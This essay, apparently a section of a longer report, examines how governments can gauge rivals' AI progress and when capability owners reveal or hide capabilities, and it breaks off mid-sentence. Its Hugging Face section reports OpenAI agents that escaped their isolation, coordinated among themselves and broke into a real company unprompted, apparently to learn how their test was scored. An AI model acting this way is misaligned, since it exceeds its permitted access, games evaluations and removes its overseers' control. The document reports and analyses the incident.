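Chips are harder to count than buildings. Pruet and colleagues put the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, at more than five million in the United States alone in February 2026. They called this a rough estimate, even though they worked with OpenAI, one of the largest buyers. The main difficulty in counting China's chips is the black market. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in June 2025, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, whereas the agreed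 range for Soviet launchers in June 1961 was 50 to 100. Smuggled chips are only part of China's stock, so the relative error in the total is smaller, but nobody outside China can say by how much.

Even a perfect count would leave an analyst some way from the rival's capability. The usual reasoning runs through a product:

effective compute = chips × speed of each chip × share devoted to the training run × time × efficiency of the algorithms

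In an invented example, suppose the analyst knows the chips, their speed and the length of the run exactly. The developer might be using 10 to 60 per cent of the chips for training, and its algorithms might be one to three times as efficient as the published ones. These uncertainties multiply, so the highest estimate of effective compute is 18 times the lowest. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers effective compute a better guide to capability than raw computing power, and notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled. A factor of 18 is slightly more than four doublings, so the analyst could not tell whether the rival's new model was much like its last or several rounds of testing beyond it.

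The share of computing power devoted to training is especially hard to observe because the chips in most data centres can both serve customers and train a successor model. A site that an analyst correctly identifies as a commercial service could next month run a large number of AI systems doing research, with no new construction.

### Staff, publications and algorithms

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and he was right. A government watching a rival's AI scientists can look for similar clues in their papers, job changes and conference appearances. But an absence of papers is weaker evidence in AI than it was in 1942, because companies routinely keep their methods from commercial competitors. Papers also appear months after the work,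 and they cover only what a developer is willing to disclose.

An algorithm can fit in a few pages, so a spy can easily steal it and satellites cannot detect it. Without a spy, an analyst may have to choose between conflicting rumours. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance and might also have made its reasoning harder to read. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputed the report and said that the model wrote out its reasoning less often, but that this was unintentional. A foreign analyst would have learned that something about the model had changed, but would have needed a source inside OpenAI to find out what.

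Close observers in the same country also have to guess. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay posted on an internet forum, ranks the leading American developers by how much their own AI speeds up their engineering. It puts Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI well ahead of Google DeepMind. The ranking is informed, but it rests partly on beliefs about internal models that the public could not test.

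### Released models

Once a developer releases a model, a rival can open an account and test it. Open-weight models are even more observable, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough chips can run the model privately. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores the best proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

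During the Cold War, American analysts had to infer the accuracy of a Soviet missile from a distance, whereas an American official today can download Kimi and test it the same way as an American model. The result still depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark, or standard test, belongs to a particular era of AI, and that using one set for every model is a mistake. A measured lag of 93 days applies to one set of tasks, and a different set could make it longer or shorter.

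Outsiders can also detect a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. The first reasoning models had come out in the autumn of 2024, about a year and a half before the paper.

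Revenue is another public clue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. But a model that its developer keeps for its own research adds nothing to these figures, because customers pay only for what they can use.

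### The gap between internal and released models

Developers have always had some models that the public did not. In 2026 the delay before public release grew, partly because developers and the US government worried about safety. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives three examples: Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months and still had not released it, the government had used export controls to delay Claude Fable, and the government had restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A rival that relied on testing released models would have had less to test, although nobody meant these delays to hide American progress from China.

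The best public measure of the gap uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A model one unit better scores 73 per cent, and a model two units better scores 88. The index treats these as equal steps because of the curve its designers chose, and another curve might fit the scores about as well. It is therefore safer to trust the index on which model is better than on how much better.

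In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart of Anthropic's models to calculate the daily gap between the best internal model and the best public one. From late February to late September 2026, the gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 including the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the gap excludes any earlier weeks when only a few researchers had access.

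How much time 5 points represents depends on how fast the company is moving. In its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, a model it released in April 2026, Anthropic put its trend before Mythos at about 13.6 points a year. At that pace, 5 points take a little over four months. One estimate is that the pace has since risen 1.9 times, which would shorten that to a little over two months. Anthropic also placed Opus 4.7 about 1 point above the old trend and Mythos 5.8 points above it. A rival that tested only the models it could buy would have noticed almost no change of pace. It would have known of the larger jump because Anthropic published Mythos's score.

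A lead of a few months matters more if the internal model helps to build the next one. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September 2026 that before its general release, Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage, and that some plans had moved forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes this alongside OpenAI's own figures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for each day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. These disclosures are unusually specific, but Sottiaux made his only after the model's release, when the advantage he described was over.

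Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen. If progress speeds up, models the same number of months apart will differ more. The number of months may grow too, because a public release requires safeguards, interfaces, legal work and training in skills that matter only to customers, all of which slow the company's research. A developer close to superintelligence might also think that today's sales are worth little compared with getting there first. But developers buy their chips with money from customers and investors. Todd describes a cycle in which revenue pays for more compute, and a company that stopped releasing good models would give up that revenue while its competitors still collected it. The gap may well grow, but a leading developer seems unlikely to go years without selling anything new unless a government is paying.

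### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, had far better access to Anthropic than a foreign intelligence service would normally have. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing, benchmarks and the company's use of AI. The table gives METR's main results as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports them, with Anthropic's rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025 set at 1.

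| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its earlier pace. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It could not determine why the rate was lower when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did.

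METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. The removal shows a problem for any attempt to make AI observable. The best evidence of how fast a laboratory is improving may also help its competitors improve, whereas a photograph of a missile silo doesn't help the viewer build a missile.

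More access would not have removed the uncertainty. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Nobody at Anthropic had the answer, unlike in 1961, when American analysts were wrong about a number that some Soviet officer knew.

Well-informed outsiders underestimated the acceleration in AI, as American forecasters underestimated Soviet ICBMs in the later 1960s. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have known better, since the companies had been describing an acceleration for months. But he accepts that someone looking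 only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models on METR's chart contradicted that view.

A developer's own statements are an imperfect substitute for access. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but a foreign reader could come away more certain than Anthropic was that the factor was below 2, even if nobody intended to deceive.

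The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's review (2026) of the previous report, from February, had found the conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the level of risk. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. An intelligence officer who recruited an Anthropic engineer and asked how much faster AI made the work might get an inaccurate answer too.

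### Why measurement is getting harder

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of 20 November, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR rates a task by how long human testers need to finish it, and the update added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. Paying people to attempt longer tasks costs more.

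Many of the abilities that would matter most to a rival government can't be scored against an answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results like these show that models are better at some tasks than others, but the scores depend on the graders' opinions, and an analyst in another country might grade differently.

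Testers are also short of time and money. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Larger tests use so much computing that good security benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' reasoning would keep getting harder to monitor. If he is right, testers will lose one of their best ways to find out why a model succeeded or failed.

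Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new capabilities can surprise even the developers who trained the model, and that nobody understands very well how training compute relates to performance. A rival could therefore misjudge an internal model even if a spy delivered the developer's complete test results.

### Arnold's four monitoring problems

In his August 2025 critique in AI Frontiers, political scientist Jason Ross Arnold challenges the assumption that the United States and China could watch each other's AI closely enough to know when to sabotage it. He expects monitoring to fail because governments will watch the wrong things, progress will come in jumps, development will be dispersed, and spying to monitor a rival will look like spying to steal from it.

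Arnold objects to the usual proxies because a government counting hardware can miss a better algorithm. The invented example above supports his objection, and so does the Soviet bomb, where analysts had a reasonable theory about uranium but got the date wrong. He still wants agencies to watch hardware, but he would also have them watch talent, energy and algorithms.

The strongest reply is that hardware limits what a state can hide. Training the largest models takes enormous amounts of power and many thousands of chips, and a state would find it very hard to build such a site unnoticed. A rival that finds no large facility can rule out the largest training runs, much as analysts eventually ruled out a large Soviet ICBM force after finding no launchers beside the railways. This reply works best for a country with few chips. A country that already has dozens of large sites can start a new training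 run without building anything, so satellite images would show the same buildings as before.

Arnold fears that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival had clear intelligence about it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. METR's evidence shows much slower progress than that, since even a doubled rate leaves months between models. But observers were slow to assess the acceleration, which began around October 2025. METR published its assessment in November 2026. Anthropic had released lower estimates in between, and a government with good sources might have known sooner, but even a delay of several months is long if the rate doubles again.

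The dispersal of AI laboratories affects the United States and China differently. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries such as France. Chinese intelligence has many targets to cover, but he considers their security "shockingly lax", and American companies publish a great deal about themselves. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens much more freely, but many of them publish their weights. Washington can therefore learn a lot about the models Chinese companies have finished but rather little about the ones they are training. The number of laboratories may also overstate how hard they are to monitor, because only a few companies in either country can afford the largest training runs, and an intelligence service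 can concentrate on those.

Arnold's fourth problem, espionage, has no close parallel in the missile gap. A U-2 pilot could photograph a launch site without acquiring an ICBM, but a spy who copies an AI model's weights to judge its quality also acquires the model, and the victim cannot know which was the purpose. Ordinary use of a model can be ambiguous in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models on its answers. A government that wanted to measure Claude thoroughly would also ask it a huge number of questions through accounts that hid who was asking.

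He adds that a state might spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it is, so that its rival sees no reason to attack. Khrushchev had the opposite incentive and exaggerated his missile force. His bluff collapsed when photographs did not show the missiles, but a government that understates its AI can point to its released models, which really are weaker than the ones it has kept back.

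Leaks are the best counter to this kind of concealment. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people about models the two companies had not released. If a reporter can find that many sources, a foreign intelligence service can presumably find some. Soviet agents, for example, were inside the American atomic bomb project when most members of Congress had never heard of it. Public information is therefore a poor guide to what a rival state knows.

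Leaks are better at revealing that something exists than at measuring it. Mills's sources were employees alarmed that AI's power was outgrowing human control, but they may not know what the models could do to a particular radar network or power grid, which a rival's planners would need to know. Analysts gave weight to Penkovsky's report on the missile gap because they could compare it with satellite photographs. A Chinese analyst who hears that an internal American model is frighteningly good has much less to check the report against.

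### The surprise of DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. R1 is Arnold's main example of progress that the usual proxies missed, because DeepSeek spent much less and needed much less infrastructure than American developers did for their frontier models. He cites a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which said that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as were many leading American developers. The report inferred that US intelligence agencies "had not gone beyond initial research" and so had given no warning.

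Much of what outsiders needed to judge DeepSeek's progress was public before January 2025. In August 2024 its engineers published a paper on their cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips. In November the company released a preview of R1. In December it released V3, the model it built R1 from, with a technical report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. The report stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but the qualification got little attention in January, just as the footnote about 500 missiles had in 1958.

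Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that month that V3 was roughly in line with existing trends. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, a similar model should have cost between a third and a quarter as much by the time of V3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, that would be $7.5 million to $10 million, and V3 should have cost less still, since Amodei considered it somewhat weaker than Sonnet. The arithmetic is reasonable, although Amodei had an interest in the argument because he was defending American export controls on chips against the charge that DeepSeek had made them pointless.

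But it answers only part of Arnold's point. An analyst could have used the trend to predict that somebody would train such a model at about that cost by early 2025, but not that a little-known Chinese company would do it. For a government watching China, that was the more important fact. Trends also stop helping when the pace changes, as happened to the forecasters who expected a speed-up of 1.3 times in 2026.

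Investors had underrated DeepSeek in December, but they seem to have overrated it for at least a week in January. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues wrote that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas later Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

Since then, official American assessments have been firmer about China's aims than about the work in its laboratories. In their annual public threat assessment in March 2025, the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgment is much less specific than an estimated range of missile launchers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, came closest to a count in September, when it compared three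 DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better overall, and in software engineering and cybersecurity the best of them solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. The comparison came about six weeks after the newest of the DeepSeek models was released in August. The center could test that model so soon because DeepSeek had published the weights, but it had no comparable way to test the model that DeepSeek was training next.

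## Revealing, hiding and demonstrating a capability

The argument's third premise is that a hidden AI capability becomes known only when its owner uses it. But owners often want a rival to know about a capability, because a weapon cannot deter a government that is unaware of it. The Soviet tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba, for example, could not deter the United States, which did not know they were there. However, a rival who learns of a capability may also learn how to defeat it.

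### The owner's dilemma

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the example of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks. Moscow has not told anyone, so the machine deters nobody. Moscow faced no dilemma and simply blundered, because the machine would have worked just as well after an announcement. Revealing a clandestine capability, unlike revealing a new tank, may stop it from working. Green and Long cite alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers understood the weaknesses these methods exploit, they could repair them, and the United States might lose the capability.

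An owner that stays silent about a capability keeps it but deters nobody. If the owner announces the capability without demonstrating it, the rival probably won't believe the claim. A demonstration will convince the rival, but the rival may then develop a countermeasure.

Secrecy also makes a capability harder for its own government to use. Very few American officials have a complete view of the most secret programmes, and Green and Long write that many players lack the necessary clearances even in classified war games. One game designer called these secret capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players hear only that they exist and will work. Players in RAND's European exercises could look up their own forces before deciding how far to push, but a player who knows only that something secret will help has no good way to judge how much risk to take. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*,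 adds that a weapon may work poorly or fail if its owner never practises with it under realistic conditions.

### When it pays to reveal

Many scholars assumed that states would nearly always keep such capabilities secret. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that revealing them can pay in a long peacetime competition. Their argument amounts to a comparison. Revealing makes sense if

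political gain > chance that the rival counters the capability × military value that the owner cannot replace

The chance of a countermeasure depends on how quickly and cheaply the rival can fix the weakness, while the irreplaceable value depends on how unique the capability is. An owner with five ways to blind a radar loses little if the rival blocks one of them. The table combines these two factors, with examples from Green and Long's earlier article.

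| | Rival could fix the weakness easily | Rival would fix it slowly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | Conceal: Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command | Unclear |
| Owner has substitutes | Unclear | Reveal: American interception of Soviet air-defence radio |

The United States revealed the radio intercepts in 1983, after Soviet pilots shot down the South Korean airliner, to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Changing procedures and encryption across the Soviet air defences in response would have been expensive, and a powerful bureaucracy was likely to resist it. Canopy Wing is a weaker example, because the evidence for it comes from East German intelligence.

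Long discussed when to reveal a capability in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an interview about the theory. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, he expected revealing a capability to achieve little unless the state could make its political gains permanent. Otherwise the rival could back down, repair the weaknesses it had just learned about, and raise the same dispute two years later. He thought peacetime was a better time to reveal a capability, because the state could persuade its rival not to compete. In the 1980s, American admirals spoke openly about finding Soviet submarines because they were confident the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter ones.

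Green and Long's evidence for the theory comes mainly from one long case, submarine tracking. In that case, the Navy spy ring also told Moscow about the tracking, a disclosure that nobody in Washington had chosen.

An owner can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States let Soviet intelligence learn that its stealth aircraft were real but fed it misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA judged that Soviet knowledge of stealth had improved, but it had no evidence of a Soviet counter-stealth system. The account of the deception comes partly from one of its organisers, who had some reason to think it had worked. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken writes that partial disclosure can also make a rival spend money on defences against a weapon it only half understands.

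A rival may also respond by copying. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the risk that technology will spread this way in *Correspondence*, and in AI it is probably the larger risk. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About ten weeks later, DeepSeek released its preview of R1. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea, but every competitor could see from OpenAI's release that the approach worked. A rival cannot counter a better way of training models with a fix, so it can only try to catch up. Knowing that something is possible makes this easier, as it did for Soviet physicists after Hiroshima.

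### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are more hopeful than Long about revealing capabilities in a crisis. In their formal model, built for the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an aggressor and a defender bargain while each is unsure of the other's strength. Revealing a new weapon changes the rival's estimate of how a war would go.

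Suppose a government values a disputed island at 100, expects a war over it to cause losses worth 40, and thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Its expected gain from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 40, or 20. If the other side then reveals a weapon that lowers the government's chance of winning to 30%, the expected gain becomes a loss of 10.

In the model, a state has three reasons to reveal a capability. The first is to substitute for direct military pressure, which works only if the state has a large advantage that its rival has underestimated, and the rival notices the new weapon and revises its estimate. The second applies when the two sides are about equal. A defender can then reveal a weapon to reduce risk by making a rival leader more cautious when he is gambling because he believes he is already losing, but this requires good intelligence on that leader. The third is to compensate for a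 setback elsewhere. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons because its poor performance in Ukraine has lowered other countries' opinion of its army.

The third reason weakens the other two. If governments know that a state reveals weapons when it is doing badly, they may take a demonstration as a sign of trouble. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a badly planned reveal could cause escalation or give the rival time to develop countermeasures.

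The disagreement with Long is largely about how quickly an opponent can counter a revealed capability. In one scenario, Jensen and colleagues have China test a hypersonic missile during a standoff with the Philippines. An opponent would need years to build a defence, and the standoff would probably be over by then. But an opponent might fix a software flaw before the next round of negotiations. The strategy derived from the model therefore suits a missile much better than a cyberattack.

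The rival must also understand what it has seen. Military staffs have decades of practice working out how a new missile would affect their plans, but a general can learn very little from a higher score on a software benchmark about whether a blockade would succeed.

### Four ways a capability becomes known

A rival can learn of a hidden capability when its owner uses it or demonstrates it in public, when someone leaks or steals the secret, or when an accident exposes it.

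| How the rival finds out | What the rival learns | Whether the capability survives |
|---|---|---|
| Use against the rival | The damage, but not always the cause or the attacker | A missile does; a software attack may fail once the victim understands it |
| Public demonstration | What the owner chose to show | Usually, if the owner hides the method |
| Leak or espionage | That it exists, and sometimes exactly how it works | Uncertain, and the owner may not know that the secret is out |
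| Accident | Things the owner would have hidden, including weaknesses | Often, though the owner may withdraw it |

Missile tests and demonstrations of software flaws are at opposite extremes in how much they weaken the capability they reveal. When the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, American radar recorded the flight, and the next missile of that type worked just as well. Someone who demonstrates a software flaw usually gives the defender enough information to find and repair it. The repair may be only a few lines of code, but installing it everywhere takes much longer. The flaw therefore remains useful against slow organisations for months, though criminals and other governments can then use it too.

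Even an attack may not reveal much. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed while operators' screens showed normal readings. The attack had gone on for some time before Iran learned of the capability. Security researchers identified the worm in 2010 only because it had accidentally spread to computers elsewhere.

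### Mathematical proofs as demonstrations

In 2026 AI developers used results on famous mathematical problems to show, unusually clearly, what unreleased models could do. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a research version of Claude that had attempted the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where a function connected with the distribution of prime numbers equals zero. The model did not prove the conjecture, but it raised the proportion of those points known to satisfy it from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

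A proof that is very hard to find can still be easy to check. Alpöge published his as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The Chinese government could also check the proof without trusting anyone at Anthropic. The developer can demonstrate a capability this way without harming anyone or giving away the model or its training methods, and can repeat the demonstration with another theorem the following week.

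A proof is an incomplete measure of strength, though. It doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing they used or how much of the work was human. A checking program can settle whether a theorem is true, but not who thought of the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours among mathematicians, which OpenAI denied, about where the Navier-Stokes proof had come from.

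The Riemann proof also gave outsiders little insight into the method. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable. A proof this hard to follow suits a developer who wants to display an ability and keep its workings secret.

A foreign analyst could still see signs of rapid progress in the dates. In August a Claude model fell well short of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and 102 days later a mathematician using Claude proved it. But the second attempt may have had much more human help or computing power. Neither result shows whether Claude could break into an air-defence network.

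### Claude Mythos and the unpatched flaws

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 came much closer to revealing a military capability. A leaked draft blog post had already described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, but other governments had no way to check this.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not sell the model to the public, but gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers had similar models. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published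 a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model that customers could not buy.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical evidence. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. OpenBSD's maintainers had already fixed that flaw, so Anthropic could describe it in detail. But more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos found were still unfixed, and describing them would have helped attackers.

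For flaws that had not yet been fixed, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed formula computes from a document. In practice, nobody can work back from the hash to the document or write a different document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to publish each document once the flaw was fixed, and at most 135 days after reporting it. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that the company had possessed that document in April. Until then, nobody else can tell from the hash whether the document describes a devastating attack or something harmless. A rival in the middle of a crisis would therefore learn little from a new hash, and its only reason to trust it would be that the owner's earlier hashes had turned out to be genuine.

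Some readers did not accept the numbers. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that the 244-page document contains no count of unknown flaws and that the figure "thousands" appears only in the announcement and the technical post. This is a fair complaint about the published evidence. But contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them, and the partners could test the model on their own software. A foreign government could do neither and had to rely mostly on the repaired flaws.

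Green and Long's two considerations apply differently to a single flaw and to the model that finds flaws. A single flaw is easy to fix, so an attacker who wants to use it should hide it. The model can find more flaws, so its owner loses little by revealing a few. The model's military value would fall only if software makers repaired flaws faster than it found them. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do that, and the repairs also protect a rival's computers if they run the same software.

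The third premise is therefore wrong about the general ability but closer to the truth about the particular attack. After April, every government knew, without having been attacked, that Anthropic had a model that was extraordinarily good at finding flaws. Governments still did not know which flaws the model might find in their own networks, or whether American agencies had kept any for themselves. Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

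The premise is also incomplete because the incentive to reveal a capability depends on who owns it. A company has customers, investors and possible recruits to impress, and it may want to give a warning for safety reasons. A government that had built Mythos in its own laboratory might not have announced it. E. J. Herold, a former NATO official who had also worked for IBM, told International Security that the technology industry was not inclined to secrecy, although he thought its firms learned it quickly when they worked for defence ministries. By 6 October, Anthropic was offering qualifying security professionals three levels of access to advanced cyber capabilities.

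### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on an investigation for METR, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release.

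Outsiders learned things from the incident that OpenAI would have left out of a planned demonstration. They learned that the prototype existed, and that large numbers of agents could organise themselves to break into a real company within days. They also learned that OpenAI had not kept control of the agents, a weakness a rival might be glad to know about. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11 to 13 July, and traces the activity that led to it back to May. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the decision to make it public was not OpenAI's alone.

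Even experts on AI risk learned something from the Hugging Face attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. If it surprised people who study such behaviour for a living, it probably surprised foreign ministries too.

But an accident reveals an ability under odd conditions. The agents were trying to pass a test that included impossible tasks, so their success does not show how well the same model would follow an order to attack a chosen military target. Outsiders also could not rerun the test. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* online quote OpenAI's statement that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The investigators could not question the prototype, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators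 write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Whether a break-in was an accident or deliberate use depends on intent, which the victim cannot observe. OpenAI could explain to Hugging Face, another company, what had happened. If the agents had entered a Chinese defence network during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe the same explanation from an American company, when a real attacker would have every reason to offer it too.

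### Bluffing about AI

A government with no secret AI capability can easily claim to have one. Khrushchev's missile bluff failed once satellites made it possible to look for the missiles, but a rival that looks for a secret model and finds nothing has learned little. A bluffing government can also explain why it offers no evidence, since a government with a real capability would refuse to give details for fear of a countermeasure.

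The same excuse makes true claims hard to believe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a model able to disable its air defences. It thinks a rival with such a model would boast of it half the time and otherwise keep quiet, and that a rival without one would bluff 30 per cent of the time. When it hears the boast, its estimate should rise to

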